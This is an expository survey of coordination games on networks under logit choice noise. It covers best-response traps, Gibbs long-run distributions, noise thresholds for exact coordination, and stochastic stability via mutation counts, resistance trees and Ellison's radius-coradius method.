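# Stochastic stability and escape times in network coordination games under logit noise

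## Coordination games on networks and why best response gets stuck

In a coordination game, people gain by doing the same thing as those they deal with. Drivers want to keep to the same side of the road, and colleagues who swap files want to use the same text editor. In a network coordination game, each person, or agent, deals only with a fixed set of neighbours and occasionally gets a chance to revise their choice. Game theorists and probabilists use these models to study how conventions form, how long they last and how new ones replace them.

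Coordination games on networks have several equilibria, and agents who always pick the best reply stay in whichever one they reach first. Models therefore usually add noise. Under the logit rule, a revising agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/η), where η is the noise level. With any noise at all, no equilibrium is permanent, though some last an extremely long time.

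### The two-action game

Two players each choose A or B. The table gives the payoff to the player who picks the row.

| | other plays A | other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **play A** | a | c |
| **play B** | d | b |

If a > d and b > c, matching the other player is always better than not matching. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of action for every player such that each action is a best reply to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. Here both playing A is an equilibrium, and so is both playing B. (There's a third, in which both players randomise. Its mixing probability will come back below as a threshold.)

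The two equilibria can be ranked in two ways. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives the players a higher payoff than the other, so the A equilibrium is payoff-dominant when a > b. An action is risk-dominant, a term from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, if it is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either action. A is risk-dominant when a + c > d + b. This is equivalent to a − d > b − c, which means a player loses more by deviating alone from the A equilibrium than from the B equilibrium.

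Payoff dominance and risk dominance can select different equilibria. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010), a survey of the economic literature, uses a game with a = 3, b = 4, c = 2 and d = 0. B is payoff-dominant because both players earn 4 there, compared with 3 at A. But A is risk-dominant because a player who fails to match gets 2 from A and nothing from B, so a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either expects 2.5 from A and only 2 from B.

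### Four payoffs down to one

Most of these numbers turn out not to matter for behaviour. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, boil the game down to one parameter. Take the two payoffs against an A-player, a and d, and subtract d from both. Then take the two payoffs against a B-player, c and b, and subtract c from both. Neither step changes the gap between a player's two options, so every best reply stays as it was. What remains is a − d for matching on A, b − c for matching on B, and zero for a mismatch. Dividing everything by b − c gives the standard game:

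| | other plays A | other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **play A** | 1 + α | 0 |
| **play B** | 0 | 1 |

with

α = [(a − d) − (b − c)] / (b − c).

A is risk-dominant exactly when α > 0. The labels are arbitrary, so we can always call the risk-dominant action A. In Weidenholzer's example, α = (3 − 2)/2 = 1/2.

In the example, the division halves every payoff gap, so an agent with logit noise η in the original game behaves exactly like an agent with noise η/2 in the standard game.

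The reduction also removes any conflict between risk dominance and payoff dominance. In the standard game, A is safer than B and also has the higher payoff, so Kreindler and Young interpret A as an innovation and B as the status quo. That interpretation fits games where a mismatch really has zero payoff, but not Weidenholzer's game, where a population that moves from B to A ends up with lower payoffs. We can use results about the standard game to predict what agents will play and for how long, but we need the original payoffs to determine whether they are better off.

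### The game on a network

Now put the agents on a graph, with a link between any two who interact. Each agent must use one action against all neighbours. Take an agent with k neighbours, of whom m play A. Adding up the payoffs over all links gives (1 + α)m for playing A and k − m for playing B. So A is the better reply when

m/k > 1/(2 + α).

This threshold is below one half whenever α > 0. It is 2/5 at α = 1/2, 1/3 at α = 1 and 1/4 at α = 2. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) uses the threshold as its basic parameter, since two games with the same threshold have the same best replies on every network.

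An agent's payoff can be summed over its neighbours, as above, or averaged by dividing that sum by the number of neighbours, k. The choice doesn't affect best response, because dividing both options' payoffs by k can't change which is larger. For noisy agents it can matter a lot. Suppose all of an agent's neighbours play B and the agent picks A by mistake. With summed payoffs, the agent loses 10 if it has ten neighbours and 1 if it has one. With averaged payoffs, it loses 1 either way. If agents make a mistake less often when they lose more by it, as under the logit rule, then well-connected agents almost never make this mistake with summed payoffs and make it as often as anyone else with averaged payoffs.

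Authors don't always make clear whether they sum or average payoffs over links. Kreindler and Young describe an agent's payoff as a sum over links, but the choice rule they analyse depends only on the share of neighbours playing A, so their model is an averaged one. Montanari and Saberi (2010) use sums throughout *The spread of innovations in social networks*. Comparing escape times from the two papers without accounting for this difference would be a mistake.

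With summed payoffs the whole network has a single scorecard, the potential Φ:

Φ = (1 + α) × (number of A–A links) + (number of B–B links).

If the agent above switches from B to A, m new A–A links appear and k − m B–B links vanish, so Φ changes by (1 + α)m − (k − m), which is exactly the change in the agent's own payoff. In the general game the potential is (a − d) times the number of A–A links plus (b − c) times the number of B–B links. This equals Φ multiplied by b − c, so the reduction only rescales differences in potential. With averaged payoffs, an agent's gain is the change in Φ divided by k. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, this is only another change of scale. If linked agents have different numbers of neighbours, no function can match everyone's gains exactly, though Φ still rises with every improving switch.

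### Revising one at a time

At each step, one agent, drawn uniformly at random, switches to the best reply to its neighbours' current actions. Agents don't forecast. In *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (Xia, McAvoy and Su, 2025), an indifferent agent keeps its current action.

This is a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. The state is the list of all agents' actions, so n agents give 2ⁿ states. A state is absorbing if the chain can never leave it, and under this rule the absorbing states are exactly the Nash equilibria in which no agent randomises. In Weidenholzer's definition, the basin of attraction of an equilibrium consists of the states from which best response reaches it with positive probability. Basins can overlap because the order of revision is random, so a single state may lead to different equilibria on different runs.

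Every switch raises Φ, so the chain never returns to a state it has left, and because there are finitely many states, it must eventually stop. Dall'Asta (2021) describes this geometrically in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, where the equilibria are the local maxima of the potential and best response climbs until it reaches one. Xia and colleagues credit a general convergence result for coordinating agents to *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, by Ramazi, Riehl and Cao.

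One-at-a-time revision matters here because best response can cycle forever when all agents revise at once. Morris gives the standard counterexample, a line on which odd-numbered agents play one action and even-numbered agents the other. Under simultaneous revision, every agent switches actions in every round.

### A ring of six

Six agents sit in a circle, each with two neighbours. A single A-neighbour is enough to make A the best reply, because a share of one half is above the threshold.

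All-A is absorbing, and so is all-B, since in all-B nobody has an A-neighbour. Suppose one agent plays A and the other five play B. The A-player's best response is B, while its two neighbours' best response is A. With probability 1/3, the A-player revises first and the ring returns to all-B. With probability 2/3, one of the neighbours revises first, creating two adjacent A-players who never switch back because each has an A-neighbour. A then spreads to their outer neighbours and around the rest of the ring.

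Hence all-A and all-B are the only equilibria. Of the 64 states, 46 contain two adjacent A-players and are certain to reach all-A. Apart from all-B itself, the remaining 17 states can reach either equilibrium, sometimes with very uneven odds. From the alternating pattern ABABAB, for example, the chain reaches all-B with probability only 1/15. All-B is nevertheless absorbing. A population that starts there stays there, because without mistakes no player switches first. Xia and colleagues likewise find only these two equilibria when the agents are arranged on an open line, except when the threshold is exactly one half.

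### A four-by-four grid

On a grid the picture changes. Take 16 agents on a four-by-four square, and wrap the edges round so that the top row touches the bottom row and the left column touches the right. Everyone now has four neighbours. Let α = 1, so that A–A pays 2 and B–B pays 1. Weidenholzer points out that a small square of A-players is stable in this game:

    B B B B
    B A A B
    B A A B
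    B B B B

Under best response, no agent switches. Each A-player has two A-neighbours and earns 4, but would earn only 2 by switching to B. Each B-player next to the block has one A-neighbour and three B-neighbours and earns 3, but would earn only 2 by switching to A. The four agents in the corners of the diagram have no A-neighbours, so they have no reason to switch either.

The mixed pattern is a local maximum of the potential Φ. The grid has 32 links, so Φ is 64 at all-A and 32 at all-B, but only 28 at the mixed pattern. The agents are stuck there because any switch by a single agent would lower Φ further.

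Whether a grid has such pockets depends on α, as Blume (1993) showed for the nearest-neighbour grid in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*. When the threshold is below 1/4, which in the standard game means α > 2, one A-neighbour out of four is enough for a player to choose A, and only the two consensus states are absorbing. A lone A-player in the interior then takes over with probability 4/5, by the same race as on the ring but with four neighbours instead of two. When the threshold is between 1/4 and 1/2, separate rectangles of A-players can persist among B-players.

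### When mixed patterns survive

Morris's notion of cohesion explains the difference between the ring and the grid. A group is p-cohesive if at least a share p of each member's neighbours are also in the group. With the threshold q = 1/(2 + α), a mixed pattern is an equilibrium when the A-players form a q-cohesive group and the B-players form a (1 − q)-cohesive one. Morris studied infinite populations, but the condition is the same on a finite network.

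On the ring, B-players bordering an A-group switch to A, because at most half of their neighbours play B and they need a share of at least 1 − q, which is more than half. On the grid with α = 1, B-players need two thirds of their neighbours to play B. Those beside the block of A-players have three quarters, so they stay with B.

Mixed patterns are also impossible when everybody is linked to everybody. Players don't count themselves as neighbours, so each B-player has one more A-playing neighbour than each A-player does. If the A-players are content, the B-players must want to switch. Only consensus is therefore stable in a well-mixed population, a result that *Nonlinear Nonlocal Diffusion Equations for the Analysis of Coordination* (2025) traces to early work by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and by Itzhak Gilboa.

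Sparse networks with tight local groups can have very many equilibria. Xia and colleagues count them for a chain of hubs, each with its own leaves, which are agents whose only neighbour is that hub. A leaf always copies its hub. If a hub has enough leaves, they outweigh the neighbouring hubs, so each hub can hold either action whatever the other hubs play, and n hubs give 2ⁿ equilibria. With α = 1, four leaves per hub are enough. Ten hubs with five leaves each, plus one extra leaf at each end, make a network of 62 agents with 1,024 equilibria.

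Even when a network has many equilibria, best response may not reach them equally often. Xia and colleagues also simulated networks of 30 agents with four neighbours on average and a threshold of 0.37 (α of about 0.7). Each agent started on A or B by a coin flip, and they ran the process 30 million times on each network. The most common endpoint was all-A, but this is only limited reassurance because about half the agents started on A, well above the threshold.

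Dall'Asta varied the share of agents starting on A, on random networks of up to 50,000 agents with four neighbours each and a threshold of 0.35. When few agents started on A, best response halted at equilibria with few A-players. Above a critical starting share, the outcome jumped to all-A. Dall'Asta estimates that the number of partly coordinated equilibria, where best response can get stuck, grows exponentially with the number of agents.

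Under best response, the starting point and the order of revision determine the outcome, and that outcome is final. If agents make occasional mistakes, it is no longer final, because enough mistakes in the right places will move the population out of any equilibrium. This raises the questions of which equilibrium the noisy process favours in the long run and how long the others last. Montanari and Saberi study the second question for a superior technology arriving in a population that already uses something else, asking how long the new technology takes to become widespread.

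## The logit choice rule and the long-run distribution it produces

To work out how a noisy population behaves, we need to know how often agents make each kind of mistake. Suppose a revising agent would earn u(A) from playing A against its neighbours' current actions, and u(B) from playing B. Under the logit rule it picks A with probability

P(A) = exp(u(A)/η) / [exp(u(A)/η) + exp(u(B)/η)]

and otherwise picks B. Many authors write the rule with β = 1/η instead of η. Dividing P(A) by P(B) and taking logarithms gives the log-odds form:

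ln[P(A)/P(B)] = β[u(A) − u(B)].

The choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two payoffs. Each time the gap grows by η, the odds in favour of the better action are multiplied by e, about 2.7. At β = 0 the agent chooses each action with equal probability, and as β goes to infinity the rule approaches best response. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2011) therefore treats β as a measure of how rational the players are.

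An agent on a ring can make three different mistakes. The table gives their probabilities for α = 1 and summed payoffs.

| η | β | picks B with one neighbour on each action (loses 1) | picks A with both neighbours on B (loses 2) | picks B with both neighbours on A (loses 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.00034 |
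| 0.25 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.00034 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.000045 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Halving η squares the odds of a mistake, so mistakes that are already rare become far rarer.

Blume brought this rule into the study of games on networks in 1993, in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, which is about players on a lattice. The rule is older, and Blume's *Population Games* (1995) traces this kind of random choice to work by Thurstone in 1927. Some authors also credit the rule to Blume's paper on best response on a grid (journal version 1995), discussed in the previous section. But players in that paper always choose a best reply, so it has no logit noise.

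### Two ways to derive the rule

The exponentials may look arbitrary, but they follow from either of two simple stories about the agent.

In the first story the agent always picks the better action, but its payoffs have a part that the modeller can't see. At each revision it compares u(A) + ηε₁ with u(B) + ηε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are fresh independent draws from the standard extreme-value distribution. A draw from this distribution falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Write Δ for u(A) − u(B), and suppose that ε₁ turns out to be x. Then the agent picks A if ε₂ is below x + Δ/η, which has probability exp(−exp(−x) · exp(−Δ/η)). To average this over x, weight it by the density of ε₁, which is exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)), and substitute y = exp(−x):

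P(A) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−y[1 + exp(−Δ/η)]) dy = 1/[1 + exp(−Δ/η)].

This is the logit rule again, with numerator and denominator divided by exp(u(A)/η). The hidden part has a standard deviation of about 1.28 times the noise level η. In *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, Blume and Durlauf admit that the extreme-value distribution is strange, but they find the resulting choice rule natural because it makes the log-odds proportional to the payoff gap.

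In the second story there are no hidden payoffs, but precision is costly. The agent chooses the probability p with which it will play A. The entropy of this choice, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), measures its randomness. Entropy is zero if the agent is certain to play one action and reaches its maximum, ln 2, at a coin toss. Let the agent maximise

p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B) + ηH(p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the log-odds form, Δ = η ln[p/(1 − p)]. Since H is concave, this solution is the maximum. The parameter η sets how heavily precise choices are penalized, so for a given Δ, a higher η moves p closer to 1/2.

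An observer who sees only the agents' actions can't tell the two stories apart, but the stories differ on what counts as a mistake. In the first, the agent does what is best for it and only looks mistaken to someone who doesn't know its full payoffs.

### Why there is a unique long-run distribution

All-A and all-B are absorbing under best response, but the logit rule gives every action positive probability at every revision, so no state is absorbing. The chain can move from any action profile to any other in at most n revisions, because the agents whose actions differ between the two profiles can revise one after another, each switching to its action in the second profile.

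A finite Markov chain with this property has exactly one long-run distribution. A revising agent may also keep its current action, so the chain can't cycle between groups of states in a fixed order. The probability of each profile therefore converges to its value in the long-run distribution, whatever the starting point. This value is also the share of time the process spends in that profile over a very long run.

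Auletta and colleagues point out that a unique long-run distribution removes the problem of choosing between equilibria. But the chain may take an extremely long time to come near this distribution, and until then the distribution gives little information about what agents are doing.

### Detailed balance and the Gibbs distribution

With summed payoffs, we can write down the long-run distribution because when one agent switches, the potential Φ from the previous section changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. In *Population Games*, Blume shows that for any two-player game with a potential, summing that potential over links works the same way on any finite graph.

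Take two profiles x and y that differ only in the action of one agent, who plays B in x and A in y. To move from x to y, the chain must select this agent, which has probability 1/n, and the agent must then pick A. So

P(x→y) = (1/n) · exp(u(A)/η) / D,

P(y→x) = (1/n) · exp(u(B)/η) / D,

where D = exp(u(A)/η) + exp(u(B)/η). D is the same on both lines because the agent's neighbours play the same actions in x and y. Dividing one line by the other gives

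P(x→y) / P(y→x) = exp([u(A) − u(B)]/η) = exp([Φ(y) − Φ(x)]/η).

Now give each profile the probability

π(x) = exp(Φ(x)/η) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(Φ/η) over all 2ⁿ profiles. The ratio above then becomes

π(x) · P(x→y) = π(y) · P(y→x).

This is the detailed balance condition. It means that in the long run the chain moves from x to y as often as from y to x. Since the flows between every pair of profiles cancel, π stays the same from one step to the next and is the long-run distribution. Physicists call it a Gibbs distribution.

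The derivation assumes that agents revise one at a time, and the formula generally fails if everyone revises at once. It also requires the game to have a potential, since Blume shows that a process with logit choice satisfies detailed balance if and only if the game has one.

Economic models used such distributions before Blume's work. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, trace these models back to Föllmer in 1974, but credit Blume with recognising that Gibbs distributions can be interpreted in terms of logit choice.

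### The odds of all-A against all-B

On a network with m links, Φ is (1 + α)m at all-A and m at all-B. The normalising sum Z cancels when we divide one probability by the other, so

π(all-A) / π(all-B) = exp(αm/η).

With α = 1 and η = 1, these odds are e⁶, or about 400 to 1, on the ring of six. On the four-by-four grid, which has 32 links, they are e³², or about 8 × 10¹³ to 1. A mixed pattern on the grid with a square block of four A-players has a potential 4 below that of all-B, so in the long run the process spends about 55 times as much time in all-B as in any one such pattern.

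The shape of the network doesn't enter the formula. A ring of 32 agents also has 32 links, so it has the same odds as the grid, even though the two networks take very different times to get from all-B to all-A at low noise.

### The Ising model of magnetism

The Ising model is physicists' standard simple model of a magnet. Each atom points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. To see the connection, write sᵢ = +1 if agent i plays A and sᵢ = −1 if it plays B, and let kᵢ be its number of neighbours. The potential becomes

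Φ = constant + (2 + α)/4 × (sum of sᵢsⱼ over all links) + α/4 × (sum of kᵢsᵢ over all agents).

The first sum is larger when more neighbours match. The second acts as an external magnetic field pointing up, towards A. If α = 0, neither action is risk-dominant and there is no field. The noise level η corresponds to temperature. Auletta and colleagues note that the logit process is the same as Glauber dynamics, which physicists use to simulate the Ising model.

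If every agent has the same number of neighbours, the field is uniform. Otherwise it is stronger on agents with more neighbours, who have more at stake. Dall'Asta also draws each agent's threshold at random. The game still has a potential and corresponds to the random-field Ising model, in which the field varies randomly from atom to atom.

Because of this connection, game theorists can use decades of results from physics, but those results apply to games with summed payoffs or to networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours.

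### Averaged payoffs and unequal degrees

An agent's degree is its number of neighbours. With averaged payoffs, an agent of degree k behaves exactly as it would with summed payoffs and noise kη. If all agents have the same degree K, the Gibbs formula still holds, with Kη in place of η. If degrees differ, agents with higher degree are in effect noisier, and the formula no longer holds.

Blume and Durlauf show this with three agents on a line. In the standard game, if all three start at B, an end agent and the middle agent can switch to A in either order.

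- If the end agent goes first, it loses 1, because its only neighbour plays B. The middle agent then has one neighbour on each action and gains α/2. The total is α/2 − 1.
- If the middle agent goes first, it also loses 1, since it averages over two B-neighbours. The end agent then gains 1 + α. The total is α.

If the game had a potential, both totals would equal the difference in potential between the same two profiles. But the totals differ by 1 + α/2, so the game has no potential. With summed payoffs, both totals are α − 1.

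As a result, the process tends to cycle in one direction. In one such loop, the middle agent switches to A, the end agent follows, the middle agent switches back to B, and the end agent follows again. Starting from all-B, the chain is exp((1 + α/2)/η) times as likely to go through this loop as to go through it in reverse, which is about 4.5 times when α = 1 and η = 1. Intuitively, the end agent has only the middle agent to match, so it is usually the one that follows.

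Blume and Durlauf's general condition is that a Gibbs distribution exists only if, for every pair of agents i and j, the weight i puts on matching j times i's β equals the weight j puts on matching i times j's β. They derive two empirically testable predictions. Where the Gibbs formula holds, the long-run process has the same statistics forwards and backwards in time. And once we know what an agent's neighbours are doing, knowing what distant agents are doing doesn't help us predict its action.

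Without a potential, the chain still has a unique long-run distribution, but finding it requires solving a system of 2ⁿ equations. The process is also no longer guaranteed to favour the profile with the highest Φ at low noise. *The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) shows that logit choice can fail to select the potential's maximum outside exact potential games, where payoff changes equal changes in the potential. So the formula applies to Montanari and Saberi's summed model on every network, but to Kreindler and Young's averaged model only when every node has the same degree.

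### Large networks at fixed noise

All-A has the highest potential, so it is always the single most likely profile in the Gibbs distribution. But in a large network at a fixed noise level, its probability is small, because at least one player is almost always making a mistake.

On a ring, we can calculate the normalizing constant Z exactly. It is the sum of the n-th powers of the two eigenvalues of the two-by-two matrix with exp((1 + α)/η) and exp(1/η) on the diagonal and 1 off the diagonal. For α = 1 and η = 1, the larger eigenvalue is about 7.594, while all-A contributes a factor of e² ≈ 7.389 per agent. For large n, the probability of all-A is therefore close to (7.389/7.594)ⁿ, or about 0.973ⁿ.

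| agents on the ring | long-run probability of exactly all-A | average share of agents playing A |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.85 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.065 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 96% |

This is because many profiles differ only slightly from all-A. A single B-player among A-players lowers Φ by 4, so any particular profile with one B-player is about 55 times less likely than all-A. On a ring of 1,000 players there are 1,000 such profiles, and together they are about 18 times as likely as all-A. Profiles with more B-players add further probability.

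This argument also has an entropy version. Among all probability distributions over profiles, the Gibbs distribution maximises the expected value of Φ plus η times the entropy. This is the trade-off a single agent made in the second derivation, applied to the whole population. Exact consensus has the highest Φ but no entropy.

Blume gives a similar example with a different error rule. In a population of 100, each player faces everyone else, and a revising player chooses at random with a fixed probability. The threshold for playing A is 0.4. The most likely number of A-players is 93 when the probability of a random choice is 10%, and 100 when it is 1%.

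When a paper reports a low probability for the best profile, coordination may still be very good. If we care about how many people use the better technology, the share of agents playing A is more useful. The probability of the exact profile matters in applications where a single agent's deviation spoils the result.

### How small the noise must be for exact coordination

In *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026) ask how large β must be for the best profile to have a long-run probability of at least 1 − δ. They use summed payoffs and scale the game slightly differently. In the standard game, the best profile is all-A.

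Their main bound is for networks in which everyone has K neighbours. A group of a agents can have at most aK/2 links among themselves, so a profile with a A-players has a potential of at most m + αKa/2. Replacing every profile's potential by this limit makes the sum Z easy to calculate, and gives

π(all-A) ≥ [1 + exp(−αK/(2η))]⁻ⁿ.

Setting the right-hand side equal to 1 − δ and solving for β gives a value that is always sufficient. For small δ and large n it is roughly

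β ≈ (2/(αK)) · ln(n/δ).

Wang and colleagues conclude that the minimum β is inversely proportional to K. Strictly, their theorem shows this only for the upper bound. But we can get a lower bound by counting only the n profiles with a single B-player, each of which has exp(−(1 + α)K/η) times the probability of all-A. If all-A is to have probability 1 − δ, then β must be at least

ln[n(1 − δ)/δ] / ((1 + α)K).

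Both bounds fall as 1/K and grow with the logarithm of n, so the true minimum does too, up to a constant factor.

For a ring of 1,000 agents with α = 1 and a target of 95%, the minimum β lies between 2.46 and 9.88. Its exact value is about 2.49 (η ≈ 0.40). The upper bound is about four times too high because it leaves out the links between A-players and B-players. If each agent has ten neighbours instead of two, the bounds fall to 0.49 and 1.98. Increasing the ring from a thousand agents to a million raises the required β by only about 70%.

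Extra neighbours help only because payoffs are summed, which means a mistake reduces a well-connected agent's payoff by more. If payoffs are averaged instead, neither bound depends on K, and adding neighbours does not reduce the β that the bounds require.

Wang and colleagues also prove that adding a link to any network makes the best profile more likely. In the standard game, a new link multiplies a profile's weight exp(Φ/η) by exp((1 + α)/η) if both ends of the link play A, by exp(1/η) if both play B, and by 1 if they differ. All-A always gets the largest factor, so its share of the total weight rises.

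Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed number of links is best spread evenly. They compared networks of 14 agents and 42 links, with α = 4/3, and the one in which everyone had six neighbours gave a higher probability of all-A than the randomly generated irregular networks. All these networks have the same potential at all-A, so the differences come entirely from the weights of the other profiles. One reason to expect this result is that agents with few neighbours make more mistakes. When everyone else plays A, with α = 1 and η = 1, an agent with one neighbour picks B in about 12% of its revisions, compared with only 0.03% for an agent with four.

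They prove that equal degrees (or nearly equal ones, if the links don't divide evenly) are optimal when β is small enough, meaning the noise is high. The weight of the other profiles then depends on the variance of Φ across random profiles, which is smallest when degrees are equal. At moderate β, they show only that equal degrees maximise a lower bound on the probability of all-A.

Wang and colleagues also state a result for large networks at every β, but the proof treats Φ as normally distributed across random profiles. That approximation is good for typical profiles, but at low noise Z depends on rare profiles with very high potential. On the ring with α = 1 and η = 1, for example, the normal approximation puts Z at about exp(1.85n), which is less than the exp(2n) that all-A alone contributes. At η = 2 the approximation is much closer, with an exponent of 1.17n against a true 1.20n. The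 large-network argument is therefore convincing only when noise is fairly high. They describe exact optimality at all β as an open question.

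## Which equilibrium survives as noise vanishes

For logit agents with summed payoffs, all-A has the highest potential, so by the Gibbs formula its odds against any other profile grow without limit as η goes to zero. All-A is therefore the only stochastically stable profile, meaning the only one whose long-run probability doesn't vanish in this limit.

The formula fails if the game has no potential or if agents' mistakes don't follow the logit rule. By 1993 game theorists had a more general method, which compares how hard it is for mistakes to move the population from each equilibrium to the others. It requires only the rate at which each kind of mistake becomes rare as noise vanishes.

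### Mistakes that never stop

The idea of stochastic stability began in biology, with the evolutionarily stable strategy, which a small group of mutants can't displace once nearly everyone uses it. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Foster and Young (1990) objected that this test leaves out continual random shocks. A population may recover from any single small shock but not from a run of them. Foster and Young defined stochastic stability to account for such runs, and showed that it differs from both evolutionary stability and the usual notion of an attractor. According to Imhof (2005), their model seems to be the first to add noise to continuous-time replicator dynamics, in which strategies spread when they earn more than average.

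Two papers in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* applied the idea to coordination games. The first, *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob 1993), studies a finite population where everyone meets everyone else. Each period begins with Darwinian adjustment, in which the action with the higher average payoff gains users. Then each agent mutates to the other action with the same small probability ε, whatever the effect on payoffs. Mutations can represent slips, experiments or newcomers who don't know the local custom. Weidenholzer points out that the adjustment is a form of imitation, since agents compare what A-players and B-players earn now and ignore the effect of their own switch.

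### A dormitory with ten students

Mailath and colleagues illustrate the model with a dormitory of ten students, each of whom uses one of two computers. When two students meet, they earn 2 each if both have the better computer, 1 each if both have the worse one, and nothing if their computers differ. This is the standard game with α = 1.

Suppose z of the ten students use the better computer, A. Each of them meets z − 1 other A-users, for an average payoff of 2(z − 1)/9. Each B-user meets 9 − z other B-users, for an average payoff of (9 − z)/9. A does better when 3z > 11, so it needs at least four users. It therefore takes four mutations to leave all-B and seven to leave all-A.

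If everyone adopts the better-paying computer within a period, the binomial distribution gives the waiting times. At a mutation rate of ε = 0.1, at least four of the ten students mutate in 1.28% of periods, so the mean wait is 78 periods. Mailath and colleagues report a wait of about 100,000 periods for the move out of all-A. The table adds two lower mutation rates.

| mutation rate ε | mean periods to leave all-B | mean periods to leave all-A |
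|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78 | 110,000 |
| 0.05 | 970 | 12 million |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 860 billion |

At ε = 0.1 the dormitory already spends 99.9% of its time in A's basin. As ε falls, the wait to leave B's basin grows like 1/ε⁴ and the wait to leave A's grows like 1/ε⁷, so the share of time near all-B goes to zero. In larger populations, switching from B to A also takes fewer mutations than switching back whenever A is risk-dominant, apart from rounding in small groups.

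But the number of mutations needed grows with the population. In a dormitory of 100 students, leaving all-B takes 34 mutations, and at ε = 0.1 the mean wait is about 14 billion periods. Mailath and colleagues warned of this themselves. Weidenholzer recounts their example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people regard as inefficient but which has so many users that independent mutations are very unlikely to replace it in any reasonable time. In such cases, history is a much better guide to behaviour than the long-run distribution.

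### Learning from a sample of the past

The second paper, *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), selects the same equilibrium using a different model. Each period, new players are drawn from a large population, one for each role in the game, such as buyer and seller. Each player sees a random sample of r of the last m rounds and plays a best reply to it, but occasionally makes a mistake.

The state of this process is the record of the last m rounds, so the mistakes needn't happen at the same time. They only have to stay on record long enough to appear together in a player's sample. With the dormitory's payoffs and r = 10, a player switches to A after seeing four A's and to B after seeing seven B's. If the record is long enough compared with the sample, it again takes four mistakes to change the convention to A and seven to change it to B. But these numbers depend on the sample size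 and don't rise with the population.

### Transition costs and rooted trees

With two equilibria, comparing four with seven is enough. Young also proved a theorem for any number of equilibria, building on methods that Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed for randomly perturbed systems.

A step has resistance c if its probability shrinks like exp(−c/η) as the noise level η goes to zero. Under uniform mutations, with mutation probability ε = exp(−1/η), a step that needs k mutations has a probability of order εᵏ and therefore resistance k, while a best reply has resistance zero. The resistance of a path is the sum of the resistances of its steps, and the resistance of moving from one equilibrium to another is the minimum over all paths from the first to the second.

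Each equilibrium is represented by a point. A tree rooted at an equilibrium X has one arrow leaving every other equilibrium, and following the arrows from any point leads to X. The resistance of a tree is the sum of the resistances of its arrows. By Young's theorem, an equilibrium is stochastically stable exactly when it is the root of a tree with the lowest resistance of all such trees.

This follows from an exact formula for finite Markov chains in which every state can reach every other. The long-run probability of a state is proportional to a sum over all trees rooted at that state, where each tree contributes the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. At low noise this product is roughly exp(−R/η), where R is the tree's total resistance, so the tree with the least resistance dominates the sum. States that aren't equilibria add nothing to this minimum, since best responses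 have zero resistance and lead from those states to an equilibrium.

Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, has an example with three equilibria. A large population chooses between actions 0 and 1, revising one agent at a time. The advantage of action 1 depends on how many people play it:

| share playing 1 | below 5/9 | 5/9 to 6/9 | 6/9 to 8/9 | above 8/9 |
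|---|---|---|---|---|
| payoff advantage of 1 | −1 | +6 | −3 | +5 |

Under best response the population comes to rest at a share of 0, 2/3 or 1. Call these Low, Middle and High. To get from Low to Middle, 5/9 of the population must mutate against their own interest, after which best response does the rest. Measured in ninths of the population, the costs are 5 from Low to Middle, 1 from Middle to Low, 2 from Middle to High and 1 from High to Middle. Any route between Low and High passes through Middle, so the cheapest trees are:

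- rooted at Low: High → Middle → Low, cost 1 + 1 = 2
- rooted at Middle: Low → Middle and High → Middle, cost 5 + 1 = 6
- rooted at High: Low → Middle → High, cost 5 + 2 = 7

Low is stochastically stable. In a population of 90, each ninth is ten people, so the odds of Low against Middle grow like 1/ε⁴⁰.

### Radius and coradius

The number of trees grows quickly with the number of equilibria, reaching 100 million for each root when there are ten. Finding the one with the least total resistance also doesn't directly give a waiting time. Ellison (2000) introduced a shortcut in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...* that often avoids the trees and also bounds the wait.

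The radius R(X) of an equilibrium X is the minimum resistance of any path out of its basin. The basin here contains only states from which best response is certain to reach X. The coradius CR(X) is the minimum resistance of a path to X, taken from the starting state where that minimum is largest. If R(X) > CR(X), then X is the only stochastically stable equilibrium. In the dormitory, all-A has radius 7 and coradius 4.

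Ellison's more powerful version takes account of stops along the way. Suppose a path from some state to X passes through the equilibria L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ, where Lᵣ is X. Its modified cost is

c(path) − R(L₂) − R(L₃) − … − R(Lᵣ₋₁).

The modified coradius CR\*(X) is the lowest modified cost of any path to X, again from the worst starting state. If R(X) > CR\*(X), then X is the only stochastically stable equilibrium, and the expected time to reach it from any state is at most of order ε^(−CR\*(X)).

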